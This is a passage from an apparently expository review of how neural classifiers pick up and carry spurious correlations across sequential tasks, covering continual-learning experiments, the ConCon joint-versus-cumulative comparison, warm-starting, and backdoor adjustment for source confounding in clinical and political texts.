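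Bias also accumulated across tasks. The researchers used LwF to train the networks on sequences of five tasks, and biased anywhere from none to all of the first four, chosen at random. The flip rate on the unbiased fifth task rose with the number of biased tasks. Part of this rise may be due to how recent the bias was, because the more tasks are biased, the more likely the fourth is one of them.

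Networks could accumulate two different biases. When gender predicted the label in the first face task and smiling predicted it in the second, networks mostly relied more on both in the third. With LwF and EWC, the smiling bias transferred most at a middle setting. Lee and colleagues suggest that a very stable network learns less of the second task's bias and so transfers less of it to the third.

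### Opposite biases and replay

Lesort's argument for replay should be strongest when a spurious feature predicts one label in the first task and the opposite label in the second. Lee and colleagues tested this on the faces, using the largest possible memory of earlier pictures. In the first task, most of the women were young and most of the men were old. The second task reversed these proportions.

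Replay worked when the tasks were otherwise alike, leaving an accuracy gap between men and women of about three points on both tasks. It failed when everyone in the first task had a closed mouth and everyone in the second had a slightly open one, with gaps of 63 points on the first task and 44 on the second. The network had apparently learned both correlations and used the mouth to choose between them. In the first task's test, it was right on only 33% of the pictures that went against that task's correlation (young men and old women), compared with 96% of the others.

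This result matters for courts because judgments from different years usually also differ in things like vocabulary or layout. If a phrase used to accompany wins and now accompanies losses, a network trained on both periods could use those differences to tell old judgments from new ones and apply each period's correlation to that period's judgments. *Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) also found that networks can easily ignore spurious features when they learn tasks jointly but have more trouble when they learn them in sequence.

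### One small test on text

Lee and colleagues repeated the two-task experiment on text, using MultiNLI and WANLI, two collections of sentence pairs labelled "implies", "contradicts" or neither. The spurious feature was a negation word in the second sentence, such as "never", which tends to occur in pairs labelled "contradicts". They trained networks on MultiNLI and then on WANLI, varying the bias in one of the two. Bias transferred in both directions, and its extent again depended on the balance between stability and plasticity.

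This is the closest evidence to the case of legal text, but it is limited. The results appear only as plotted points in an appendix. The researchers measured reliance on negation words only indirectly, by comparing accuracy on sentences with and without them rather than by inserting or removing them. They did not test a longer sequence of texts or try their own remedy on text. In a similar test on satellite photographs, bias transferred between real periods of time. The first task used pictures from 2010, the second used pictures from 2016–2017, and the spurious feature was whether a picture came from America or Asia.

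In another text experiment, *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), EWC was useful because the second dataset was corrective. Further training reduced the bias while the EWC penalty preserved more of the original accuracy, but the experiment did not test whether bias passes from one task to another. Newer work still mostly uses images. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026), for example, again uses skin tone and added noise as its spurious features.

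### A balanced sample and a new last layer

Lee and colleagues propose a remedy called group-class balanced greedy sampling. As the network learns each task, the method stores a small sample with equal numbers of pictures for every combination of class and group (for example, colour or grey). If it can store 2,000 pictures and there are 100 classes and two groups, it keeps ten pictures per combination. After the last task, the method retrains only the network's last layer on this sample, a technique that also works outside continual learning. Colour doesn't predict the class in the balanced sample, so using it would do little to help the retrained layer classify the pictures.

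The table shows results with the larger of two sample sizes. Bias is the flip rate for the CIFAR pictures and for a third dataset, where visual noise was the spurious feature. For the faces, it is the accuracy gap between groups. ER is plain replay, and iCaRL and EEIL are two other replay methods.

| Pictures | Method | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Bias before (%) | Bias after (%) |
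|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR (colour) | LwF | 67.81 | 70.80 | 28.25 | 17.97 |
| CIFAR (colour) | ER | 67.90 | 66.30 | 25.62 | 18.12 |
| CIFAR (colour) | PackNet | 55.01 | 55.06 | 33.75 | 29.16 |
| Faces | LwF | 95.54 | 94.21 | 29.41 | 23.12 |
| Faces | EWC | 94.99 | 89.66 | 28.41 | 16.65 |
| Noise | iCaRL | 36.79 | 41.77 | 34.55 | 12.92 |
| Noise | EEIL | 46.45 | 43.03 | 26.49 | 17.53 |

Bias fell in every row and in all but one of the other combinations that Lee and colleagues tried. The exception was a replay method on the face images, where the gap rose from 26.28% to 28.16%, a change within the spread between runs.

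LwF normally stores no old pictures, so its gain in accuracy may come partly from the 2,000 examples that the remedy gave it. The comparison with ER is fairer because both versions had a memory of the same size, and there accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The fall from 28.25% to 17.97% combines bias learned within a task with bias transferred from other tasks, because every CIFAR task in this experiment had its own randomly chosen colour bias.

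The method changes only the last layer, so the layers below may still represent the pictures in a biased way, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. iCaRL, the only method for which they retrained the whole network, showed the largest fall on the noisy pictures. This fits the concern about the lower layers, although iCaRL also classifies pictures differently from the other methods.

The method also needs a group label for every picture it might store. In court judgments, a program could easily record whether a known phrase occurs, but researchers cannot balance a sample for an artefact they have not noticed. Even with labels, there may be too few examples of the rarer combinations. At the strongest colour bias, each CIFAR class has only about five pictures of the rarer kind, half of what the larger sample needs.

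### When forgetting is useful

If stability preserves bias, some forgetting should help. *Learning without Prejudices* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) calls the loss of a spurious correlation "benign forgetting" and the loss of useful knowledge "malignant forgetting". To preserve useful knowledge, its method generates artificial versions of the network's earlier internal representations and trains the network on them. To encourage the network to forget spurious correlations, it alters the representations of new examples and uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent related examples similarly and unrelated ones differently.

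The distinction makes sense, but it is hard to apply during training because accuracy on an old task can fall in either case. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) makes the more general point that networks learn most efficiently with a moderate amount of forgetting, but a developer still has to work out which knowledge the network should lose. In *Issues for Continual Learning in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023), researchers trained networks on an unbiased task and then a biased one, and tried to remove only the bias by applying an established debiasing method to the second task. Bias on the second task fell, but so did accuracy on the first.

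Bayasi and colleagues make forgetting more selective by removing parts of the network. They first train it with a loss that favours easy pictures, assuming that these are the ones a spurious feature helps to classify. They remove the 60% of units that respond most strongly to the easy pictures compared with the hard ones, retrain the rest, and freeze what remains for that task. On the full set of skin photographs, overall accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 41.4% for PackNet. The difference between skin tones in how often the network recognised a condition was 0.202, compared with 0.425 for PackNet. The method needs no labels for skin tone, but it could also remove useful units, since relevant features make some pictures easy to classify.

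### Finding the exceptions without group labels

Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues (2025) also avoid group labels in *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, but they change which examples a replay method stores. In their face experiments, each of eight tasks concerned a different attribute, such as wearing a necklace, and gender matched the attribute in 95% of the training pictures. A memory of 1,024 randomly chosen pictures would hold about 128 per task. Only about six of those would go against the correlation, so replaying the memory would mostly teach the correlation again.

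The Learning without Shortcuts method uses the network's errors to find pictures that don't follow a spurious correlation. After five passes through a new task's data, the network has usually learned the spurious feature, so its loss tends to be low on pictures that follow the correlation and high on those that don't. The method divides the range of losses into equal intervals and reserves the same number of places in memory for each. It also groups similar pictures within each class and gives more weight in training to small groups and groups with many errors.

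The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over the tasks. The third dataset consists of microscope images of tissue, in which the hospital that supplied an image correlated with whether it showed a tumour. DER++ is a standard replay method.

| Method | Faces, first set (%) | Faces, second set (%) | Tissue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 14.87 | 8.12 | 48.53 |
| DER++ | 21.79 | 18.03 | 53.40 |
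| Jeon and colleagues' method | 19.40 | 13.44 | 54.40 |
| Learning without Shortcuts | 58.84 | 50.91 | 80.40 |
| Balanced greedy sampling | 55.68 | 56.56 | 77.55 |

Guessing would score 50%. Ordinary replay scored far below that on the faces, as expected of a network that decides mainly by gender. Jeon and colleagues' method did no better than DER++ on the faces and only one point better on the tissue images. Learning without Shortcuts had no group labels but roughly matched balanced greedy sampling, which did.

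Most of the improvement came from the choice of stored pictures, and replaying randomly chosen ones left the spurious correlation almost intact. When Capitani and colleagues filled the memory at random but kept the rest of their method, worst-group accuracy on the first set of faces was 17.87%, compared with 56.98% with the loss-based memory.

The correlation was present in every task, so these experiments test whether a method can resist a bias that persists in the data. They don't show how quickly a network loses a bias once new data no longer contains it. The method also depends on high loss reliably indicating an exception to the correlation. That is plausible for necklaces, but less so for court outcomes, where a high loss may only mean that the case was close or the recorded result is wrong.

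## Why training on all the data in sequence can fail where joint training succeeds

In cumulative training, the developer keeps every old example, so by the last period the model trains on the same data as in joint training. Researchers therefore often treat the cumulative score as an upper limit for methods that store less. But Busch and colleagues found a case where a jointly trained network classified 95.7% of test images correctly and a cumulatively trained one only 72.6%.

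Each picture in their dataset, ConCon, shows four computer-generated objects. An object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, and one of eight colours. A picture is positive if it contains a sphere and a small cube, and this true rule never changes. The network learns three tasks in order, and each has its own spurious feature, which Busch and colleagues call a confounder. In the blue task, every positive picture contains a blue object and no negative picture does. The same is true of metal objects in the metal task and large objects in the large task. A network can therefore get every picture in a task right without learning the true rule.

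The dataset has two versions, which differ in whether one task's spurious feature also appears in the other tasks. In the disjoint version it does not, so no picture in the metal or large task contains a blue object. In the strict version, blue objects appear at random in both the positive and negative pictures of those two tasks.

Each task has 6,000 training pictures, half of them positive. To find out what a network has learned, Busch and colleagues tested it on neutral pictures, where the label depends only on the true rule and all other properties are random. Guessing would score 50%.

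### Which rules fit the data

A small version with only the blue and metal tasks shows why the difference matters. Let g mean that the true rule holds, c₁ that the picture contains a blue object, and c₂ that it contains a metal one. These three statements can be true or false in eight combinations.

| g | c₁ (blue) | c₂ (metal) | Strict version | Disjoint version | Answer of "blue or metal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
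| yes | yes | yes | positive in both tasks | never occurs | positive |
| yes | yes | no | positive in blue task | positive in blue task | positive |
| yes | no | yes | positive in metal task | positive in metal task | positive |
| yes | no | no | never occurs | never occurs | negative |
| no | yes | yes | never occurs | never occurs | positive |
| no | yes | no | negative in metal task | never occurs | positive |
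| no | no | yes | negative in blue task | never occurs | positive |
| no | no | no | negative in both tasks | negative in both tasks | negative |

In the disjoint version, only three combinations occur, and "blue or metal" gives the right answer for all of them. A network can therefore learn "blue" in one task and extend it to "blue or metal" in the next without making a mistake. Remembering the earlier task perfectly doesn't help, because none of the data forces the network to drop "blue".

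In the strict version, the rule "blue or metal" is wrong for two combinations that occur in the data: a negative picture with a blue object in the metal task, and a negative picture with a metal object in the blue task. The data determine the answer for six combinations and leave it open for two, so only four rules fit all the data, and all four depend on g. In the disjoint version, five combinations are open, so 32 rules fit.

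Busch and colleagues derive the general limits on a rule r that solves all T tasks. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the limits in the strict version are:

g ∧ (c₁ ∨ … ∨ c_T) implies r, and r implies g ∨ (c₁ ∧ … ∧ c_T)

So r must give a positive answer whenever the true rule holds alongside at least one spurious feature. Where the true rule fails, r can give a positive answer only if all the spurious features are present at once. The disjoint version has looser limits:

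g ∧ (exactly one of c₁, …, c_T) implies r, and r implies g ∨ (c₁ ∨ … ∨ c_T)

Here a single spurious feature is enough to permit a positive answer, so r can ignore g altogether.

### Results on neutral pictures

Busch and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, in eleven ways and averaged the results over five runs. When they trained it directly on neutral pictures, it reached 97.0% accuracy, so it can learn the true rule. The table gives its accuracy after all three tasks for eight of the eleven ways. "Blue task" is its accuracy on new pictures from that task, which measures how well it retains what it learned there.

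| Training | Disjoint, blue task (%) | Disjoint, neutral (%) | Strict, blue task (%) | Strict, neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 50.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| EWC | 50.1 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| Replay of 100 pictures | 100.0 | 50.1 | 54.6 | 51.0 |
| Balanced greedy sampling | 95.1 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| New subnetwork for each task | 100.0 | 47.9 | 100.0 | 49.2 |
| Cumulative | 100.0 | 49.9 | 85.9 | 72.6 |
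| Cumulative, tasks shuffled | 100.0 | 50.0 | 95.2 | 89.5 |
| Joint | 100.0 | 50.0 | 98.2 | 95.7 |

In the disjoint version, every method scored about 50% on the neutral pictures, including those that remembered the blue task perfectly. Joint training failed too, so the order of the tasks can't be the cause. The networks had probably learned to label a picture positive if it contained an object that was blue, metal or large. If the objects' properties are random and evenly spread, more than 99% of neutral pictures contain at least one such object, so this rule would label nearly all of them positive and be right about half the time. The networks that remembered the earlier tasks did label most neutral pictures positive.

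In the strict version, joint training came within about one percentage point of the 97.0% the network could reach without any spurious features. Replay with 100 stored pictures stayed near chance. Balanced greedy sampling also stayed near chance, because within a task no picture breaks the link between the spurious feature and the label, so the method had nothing to balance. Giving each task its own subnetwork perfectly preserved performance on the blue task, but the network had evidently learned three separate shortcuts.

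The 23-point gap between joint and cumulative training could come from receiving the data in parts or from receiving the spurious features one at a time. In the shuffled version, which separates these causes, Busch and colleagues mixed the pictures from all three tasks, divided them into three parts and trained the network cumulatively on those. It scored 89.5%, so about 6 points of the gap came from receiving the data in parts and the other 17 from receiving the spurious features one at a time. The standard deviations of the shuffled and cumulative scores were about 5 and 6 points, so the 17-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

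A second model, which used a list of the objects' properties instead of the raw picture, showed almost no such gap, scoring 69.9% with cumulative training and 70.8% with joint training. Busch and colleagues conclude that continual learning methods suffer from "insidious continual confounding", a failure that arises only when the tasks come in sequence. However, the evidence that cumulative training suffers from it comes from only one of their two models.

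The second model's results also show that joint training doesn't guarantee that a model learns the true rule, even in the strict version. The model averaged about 90% on new pictures from the three tasks but only 70.8% on neutral ones, although it reached 80.3% on those when trained on neutral pictures. Some shortcuts still work fairly well on the combined data. By a rough calculation that again assumes random, evenly spread properties, "contains both a metal and a large object" gives the right answer for about 80% of the strict training pictures. This shortcut fails mainly on the negative pictures in the blue task.

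### Why the starting point matters

Busch and colleagues attribute the failure of methods with little or no memory to what the network retains. A network that solves the blue task by detecting blue does not need to retain anything about spheres and small cubes. When it is then trained on the metal task, its old rule conflicts with the new pictures, and it no longer has the information needed to reconcile them.

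This can't explain the failure of cumulative training, where all the old pictures are still available. Cumulative training differs from joint training in the network's starting point. The network starts the metal task having already learned to detect blue, which gives the wrong answer for about half the pictures in that task. Further training can correct these errors either by teaching the network the true rule or by making it memorize individual pictures.

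The network seems to have memorized a good deal of its training data. By the end of cumulative training, it was 99.7% accurate on its training pictures but only 86% to 91% accurate on new pictures from the same tasks, where joint training reached 98% to 99%. Busch and colleagues say this overfitting needs more study.

It also means that the 23-point gap doesn't measure reliance on spurious features alone. On new pictures from the three tasks, where the spurious features still worked, the cumulatively trained network scored about 10 points lower than the jointly trained one. On neutral pictures, its score dropped by 16 points, while the jointly trained network's dropped by only 3. The 13-point difference between those drops is better evidence of reliance on spurious features.

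### Warm-started networks

Training a network on part of the data first can make it less accurate on new examples, even without a planted spurious feature. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained image classifiers on a random half of a dataset and then on all of it, and compared these "warm-started" models with fresh ones trained on all the data from random weights. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, a warm-started ResNet-18 scored 74.4% on new pictures and a fresh one 78.0%, though both fitted their training pictures equally well. With a different optimizer, the warm-started model scored 51.7% and the fresh one 56.2%. Even a few passes through the first half lowered accuracy somewhat.

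Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones when Ash and Adams chose suitable learning rates and batch sizes. But these networks took about as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had largely forgotten the first round of training.

Ash and Adams suggest that the first round of training may rule out the simplest solutions to the full problem. They also found that, in the second round, new pictures produced much larger gradients than pictures the network had already learned. If the same happens on ConCon, the network would learn little about the true rule from the blue task's pictures, because its blue detector already classifies them correctly. This would be a sequential form of gradient starvation, though Busch and colleagues did not measure gradients.

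Busch and colleagues also compared joint and cumulative training on real photographs from ImageNet. They grouped the classes so that colour could serve as a shortcut early on. Joint training beat cumulative training by 2.4 points in a test with six classes and by 5.6 points in a larger one. These results are weaker evidence than the ConCon results because the gaps are about as large as those Ash and Adams found with randomly divided data, and neither test had a shuffled version for comparison.

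### Can a network recover from a bad start?

Ash and Adams propose a remedy called "shrink and perturb". Before each round of training, the developer multiplies every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise. When the factor was 0.6, networks that received CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 images did as well as networks retrained from scratch each time, and trained faster.

Shrinking the weights alone doesn't remove a spurious feature. Ash and Adams prove that, in a simple type of network, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every predicted label unchanged. In the one-phrase example, a factor of 0.6 would cut the weight from 2.94 to 1.77 and the predicted probability from 95% to 85%, which is still a confident "positive". But if a developer shrank the weights by this factor before every update, the weight of a phrase that had disappeared from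 the data would fall to 0.38 after four updates, ignoring the noise. The weight of a useful phrase that happened to be absent for four periods would fall just as fast.

Another remedy is to raise the learning rate. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, note that the same training step changes a network less as its weights grow. They held the size of the weights fixed and raised the learning rate again when new data arrived. On CIFAR-10, the networks reached the same final accuracy whether they had started with 10%, 50% or 100% of the data. The learning rate then has to come down again so that the network can make fine adjustments.

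*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) also found that simple changes to the training settings, such as repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, could reduce the damage. These changes helped less when the early training data were faulty for only some of the classes, and this damage was harder to detect. The effect of a stock phrase that misleads a classifier in only one type of claim might be similarly hard to remove.

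Researchers disagree on whether warm-starting does any harm under ordinary good practice. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024), data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures) closed most of the gap. *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* reports no loss under standard training schemes that include augmentation, even when training starts from a pretrained model. These findings probably apply more to the 6 points lost to ConCon's instalments than to the 17 lost to the order of the spurious features. An altered copy of a picture usually still contains its blue object, so augmentation wouldn't necessarily weaken that shortcut.

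### A hypothetical with three periods of judgments

ConCon contains no text, and Busch and colleagues leave text to future research. What follows is a hypothetical translation to courts.

Suppose a tribunal upholds a claim exactly when the employer skipped a required hearing. In the first period, template sentence A appears in every judgment that upholds a claim and in no dismissal. The same is true of sentence B in the second period and sentence C in the third. A developer updates one classifier after each period and keeps all the old judgments.

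In the strict version, judges keep using sentence A after the first period, but in both wins and losses. The full collection then contains plenty of evidence that the sentence is an unreliable predictor of the outcome. If the classifier behaved like ResNet-18, continuing to train the old model would make poor use of this evidence, and the developer would do better to train a new model on all three periods at once.

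In the disjoint version, each sentence disappears when its period ends, as might happen when a tribunal replaces its templates. Retraining from scratch would not help, because the rule "contains A, B or C" still predicts the outcome of every judgment. The developer would have to delete the sentences or find judgments in which the sentence and the outcome don't match. Otherwise, the classifier would predict a loss for every new claim, because the description of a new claim contains none of the three sentences.

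Busch and colleagues open an earlier version of the study with a similar made-up case about text, in which a model learns to predict award winners from newspaper articles published after the ceremony. If those articles praise the winners' clothes more than other people's, the model will fail on articles published before it, even if every phrase that names a winner is masked.

Real judgments differ from ConCon in ways that could make the problem better or worse. Within a ConCon task, the spurious feature always predicts the label, so training doesn't push the network to learn other features. Court artefacts, such as the word "represented" in the human rights cases, sometimes predict the wrong label, so even the first round of training gives the network some push towards other features.

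On the other hand, the true rule in ConCon is also perfectly accurate, which makes it easy for a model to learn that rule over the others in joint training. A sentence that matches the outcome in every judgment from one period, and in half of those from two other periods of equal size, matches it in two-thirds of the collection. Some genuine forecasts of court decisions are no more accurate than that, so a model trained jointly on real cases could easily still rely on such a cue.

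Courts also tend to change their templates gradually, whereas ConCon switches abruptly from one spurious feature to another. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks adapt more easily when their data change gradually. A slow change of templates might therefore do less harm, but a network that can adapt may still keep a shortcut that works on most of its data.

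The effect of training order also depends on the type of classifier. Ash and Adams found that warm-starting hardly affected logistic regression, whose loss is convex. The one-phrase classifier behaves the same way. If three periods have equal numbers of texts with the phrase, and 95% of these are positive in the first period and 50% in each of the next two, then 65% are positive overall. Given enough steps, both joint and cumulative training bring the weight to ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. For a linear model like the one Watson and colleagues trained on tribunal phrases, the order of the periods should make little difference as long as the developer keeps all the data and trains to convergence.

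Researchers could test this for neural networks by repeating the shuffled comparison on existing court data. They would train one classifier cumulatively on judgments in date order and another on the same judgments split randomly into equally large instalments. If the date-ordered classifier did worse on cases without the known artefacts, the order of the periods would be the likely cause.

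## Clinical notes from several sources: adjusting for where a text came from

A classifier trained on notes from two hospitals can learn to recognise which hospital a note came from and base its prediction partly on that hospital's past rate of a condition. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) calls this confounding by provenance. The court registry whose printed address predicts a win would cause the same problem. Clinical collections are easier to study than court judgments because they often record where each note came from, so researchers can weaken or reverse the link between source and label by choosing which notes to include.

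Ding and colleagues used 4,405 social-history sections, the part of a medical record that covers things like housing, work and substance use. The task was to tell whether a section recorded current or past drug abuse. This was true of 1,040 (41.1%) of the 2,528 sections from the University of Washington and 371 (19.8%) of the 1,877 from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records.

These rates are weak evidence of how common drug abuse was in either place. The Washington sections came from patients with chronic pain, and the team that built the collection had searched for risk factors such as drug use when choosing 71% of the original training sections. Ding and colleagues think the gap comes mostly from differences in sampling between the two sites. If so, the gap is a dataset artefact, and a classifier that relies on it will make mistakes on unselected notes.

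### How an old rate enters a new prediction

Hospitals have their own abbreviations and templates. Suppose some wording w suggests where a note was written but has no other connection with drug abuse. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, split a prediction based on such wording into two parts:

P(y | w) = Σ_z P(y | z) × P(z | w)

Here y is the label and z is the source. P(z | w) is the probability of each source given the wording, and P(y | z) is the rate of the label at that source.

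If a note's wording makes it 90% likely to have come from Washington, the predicted probability of drug abuse is 0.9 × 0.411 + 0.1 × 0.198, or 39%. If the wording makes MIMIC 90% likely, the prediction is 22%. Both figures are right on average for the training data, so training rewards the classifier for learning them.

Suppose Washington stops selecting high-risk patients and its rate falls to 10%. Its staff still use the same abbreviations, so the classifier still identifies the source and predicts 39%, when the correct figure is 11%. A test on held-out notes from the original collection would not reveal the error, because those notes have the old rate.

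*Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018) defines confounding shift as any change in P(y | z) between training and use. The confounder z can be something other than a text's source, such as gender. In the paper's example, a classifier learns to identify smokers from tweets in a sample where 90% of the women and half of the men smoke. It would then treat words that women use more often as signs of smoking, and would do badly on a new group in which only 10% of the women smoke.

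### The backdoor adjustment

For a whole text x, an ordinary classifier estimates P(y | x). By the law of total probability, this equals

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

The last factor is how likely each source is, given the text. This is where clues about the source affect the prediction. The backdoor adjustment replaces it with P(z), the source's share of the training data, which is the same for every text:

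P_adj(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

Suppose a model gives a note a 0.6 probability of recording drug abuse if the note came from Washington and 0.3 if it came from MIMIC. Washington supplied 57.4% of the notes and MIMIC 42.6%, so the adjusted probability is 0.6 × 0.574 + 0.3 × 0.426, or 0.472. Without the adjustment, the probability would depend on clues in the note about its source. It would be 0.585 if those clues made Washington 95% likely and 0.315 if they made MIMIC 95% likely.

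The developer needs to know each text's source during training but not when the classifier is in use. The formula comes from causal inference, where the left side is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if somebody sets x. Landeiro and Culotta proposed using the formula for text in 2016, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*. They kept this notation but did not interpret it causally, since using a word doesn't cause a person to belong to a class.

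The adjustment makes predictions less accurate if the rates stay the same, because the source clues are still informative. For a note that is almost certainly from Washington, 0.585 is then a better estimate than 0.472. The adjustment also doesn't update old rates. If drug abuse becomes rarer in the Washington notes, the estimate of 0.6 is too high, and averaging it with 0.3 does not correct it.

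### Why the adjustment changes the weights of words

To estimate P(y | x, z), Landeiro and Culotta add the source to the classifier's inputs as two extra features. It may seem odd that two features could matter much among thousands of words. They explain the effect with linear regression. Suppose the label depends on a word x and a source z:

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + error

If the developer leaves out the source, z, and z is related to the word, x, by z = δ₀ + δ₁x + error, the word's coefficient becomes β₁ + β₂δ₁. The unwanted part, β₂δ₁, is the strength of the source's link to the label (β₂) times the strength of its link to the word (δ₁).

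An abbreviation that has nothing to do with drug abuse has a β₁ of zero. Coming from Washington raises the rate of the label by 0.213. If the share of Washington notes is 0.8 higher among notes with the abbreviation than among those without it, a regression that leaves out the source gives the abbreviation a coefficient of 0.213 × 0.8, or 0.17. This adds 17 percentage points to the prediction for every note that contains the abbreviation. With the source included, the coefficient is zero.

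Landeiro and Culotta's classifiers use logistic regression with a penalty on the squares of the weights, so the developer can strengthen the adjustment by giving the source feature a larger value. In the example above, moving from 0.3 to 0.6 takes an increase of 1.25 in the log-odds. If the source feature has the value 1, this requires a weight of 1.25. If it has the value 10, a weight of 0.125 is enough, and the penalty is a hundred times smaller. Training then tends to use the source feature to explain differences between sources and to put less weight on words that merely reveal the source. This is similar to gradient starvation, except that here the developer wants the dominant feature to limit what the model learns from the others.

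In this kind of model, a given source adds the same amount to the log-odds of every note. Averaging over the sources therefore can't change which of two notes gets the higher probability, so any improvement in how the classifier ranks notes must come from the different word weights it learned.

Landeiro and Culotta saw this change in weights when they trained classifiers to tell Twitter users in New York from users in Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. In the strongly biased training data, 90% of the New Yorkers were men, and an ordinary classifier gave some weight to words like "makeup" and "bestie". The adjustment reduced these weights almost to zero but only slightly reduced the weights of place words like "brooklyn". The adjusted classifier was about 20 points more accurate than the ordinary one when the link between gender and city changed greatly between training and testing,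 and about two points less accurate when the link stayed the same.

### Confounding shift in political texts

Landeiro and Culotta had created the shift in the Twitter data by choosing which users to include. They also studied two political collections where the shift happened by itself.

The first task was to identify the party of Canadian members of parliament from their speeches. The Liberals governed in the parliament used for training, so a classifier could learn to recognise speeches by members of the governing party instead of speeches by Liberals. The Conservatives governed in the later parliament. The researchers added speakers from the later parliament to the training data a few at a time, refitted each classifier and tested it on other speakers from that parliament.

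With only five new speakers in the training data, the best method was to train on a small sample balanced by party and government status, which beat the other methods by 5 to 15 points. With 58, the adjusted classifier was ahead. The ordinary classifier was among the slowest to improve, but it eventually matched the one trained on the balanced sample. The adjusted classifier probably did badly at first because every Liberal in the old data was in government, so it had no examples of how a Liberal in opposition speaks. Networks trained on a single ConCon task had the same difficulty.

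The second task was to identify the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets, with health care as the confounding topic. Landeiro and Culotta trained classifiers on four-week periods from late 2013 and tested them on periods from January 2014 to August 2016. The ordinary classifier's F1 score was 0.785 when the correlation between party and topic had not changed and 0.64 when it had changed by 0.4, the largest change. The adjusted classifier scored about 8 points higher at the largest change, but its advantage over all periods together was small. Other simultaneous changes in political language could explain some of the ordinary classifier's decline, but the adjusted classifier's advantage suggests that the confounder caused part of it.

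These classifiers depended on accurate records of the confounder. When Landeiro and Culotta deliberately mislabelled more and more of the training users' genders, the benefit of the adjustment shrank and largely disappeared. In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017), the confounder is missing from the data, and the method has to predict it before adjusting for it.

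Adjusting for the wrong variable can also make a classifier worse. On Yelp reviews, controlling for the type of business improved a sentiment classifier's F1 score by up to 20% when the correlation shifted, but controlling for the reviewer's gender lowered the score slightly. Gender was hard to predict from the reviews, and a classifier trained to do so reached an F1 of only 0.64. In the regression above, δ₁ would be close to zero, so there was almost no bias to remove.

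### The test on social-history notes

Ding and colleagues tested the adjustment on the social-history sections by simulating many changes in the two sources' rates. They trained each classifier on 2,000 sections, with drug abuse in 50% of those from Washington and 20% of those from MIMIC. They measured the link between source and label as

α = (rate at MIMIC) / (rate at Washington)

so α was 0.4 in training. They then drew test sets of 500 sections with values of α from 0 to 10, keeping the overall rate of drug abuse and each source's share the same as in training. This gave 1,287 workable combinations of α and source shares, and they repeated each one five times.

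They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the proportion of positive examples, which was 0.35 when the two sources were equally represented.

With single words as features, the adjusted classifier stayed between 0.90 and 0.94, while the ordinary one ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. With sentence embeddings, the adjusted classifier scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher than the ordinary one when the shift towards more positives from MIMIC was largest. When the shift went the other way, the ordinary classifier scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher with either kind of feature.

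Ding and colleagues present this as a limit on when the adjustment helps. An α below 0.4 means that the old correlation has become stronger. If the sources are equally represented and α falls to 0.1, drug abuse appears in about 64% of the Washington sections and 6% of the MIMIC ones. The source is then an even better clue than it was in training, and the adjusted classifier does slightly worse because it gives up that clue. When α rises above 1, the correlation reverses and the same clue becomes misleading.

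Although the adjustment improved the embedding classifier more, that classifier still declined more than the adjusted word classifier as the shift grew. The word classifier was also steadier without adjustment. The embedding classifier was probably less steady because, as with the tribunal phrases, no single number in an embedding corresponds to a clue about the source. Ding and colleagues also suggest that regularised logistic regression may be too simple to make full use of embeddings.

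Every classifier in this experiment learned from the same pair of rates, and its score depends only on how it ranks the notes. The test therefore can't show whether the predicted probabilities were at the right level after a shift.

### What it would take to ignore the source

Tan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, ran a larger benchmark on BERT models. They start from an ideal called counterfactual invariance. Let X(z) be the text that would have resulted if the source had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant if

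f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for every pair of sources z and z′. In other words, the output for a patient's note would be the same if the other hospital had written it.

Nobody can observe both versions of a note, so Tan and colleagues use a condition that an invariant classifier must satisfy under their assumptions:

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

This means that, among texts with the same true label, the output is independent of the source. For example, a classifier satisfies the condition if, at both hospitals, it flags 85% of the notes that record drug abuse and 10% of those that don't. If the share of notes that record drug abuse then changes at each hospital but stays the same overall, the classifier's overall accuracy won't change, because neither figure depends on the source.

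The condition still allows the classifier to flag more notes at one hospital if more of them actually record drug abuse. The stricter condition f(X) ⊥ Z would not. The basic form of gradient reversal, which Santosh and colleagues used on human rights cases, pushes a network towards the stricter condition. Which condition is appropriate depends on how the data arose. For example, Tan and colleagues say the stricter one is right when the text influences the label, rather than the reverse, and an unrecorded factor influences both the source and the label.

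### Training on one correlation and testing on its reverse

The benchmark measures the link between source and label as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' rates of positive texts. In training this was −0.6, a ratio of about 1:4. Because half the texts were positive and half came from each source, about 20% of one source's texts were positive and 80% of the other's. In the main test it was +0.6, which swaps the two rates.

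Tan and colleagues used three collections in which the confounder was a real source:

- The social-history sections, with the two institutions as sources.
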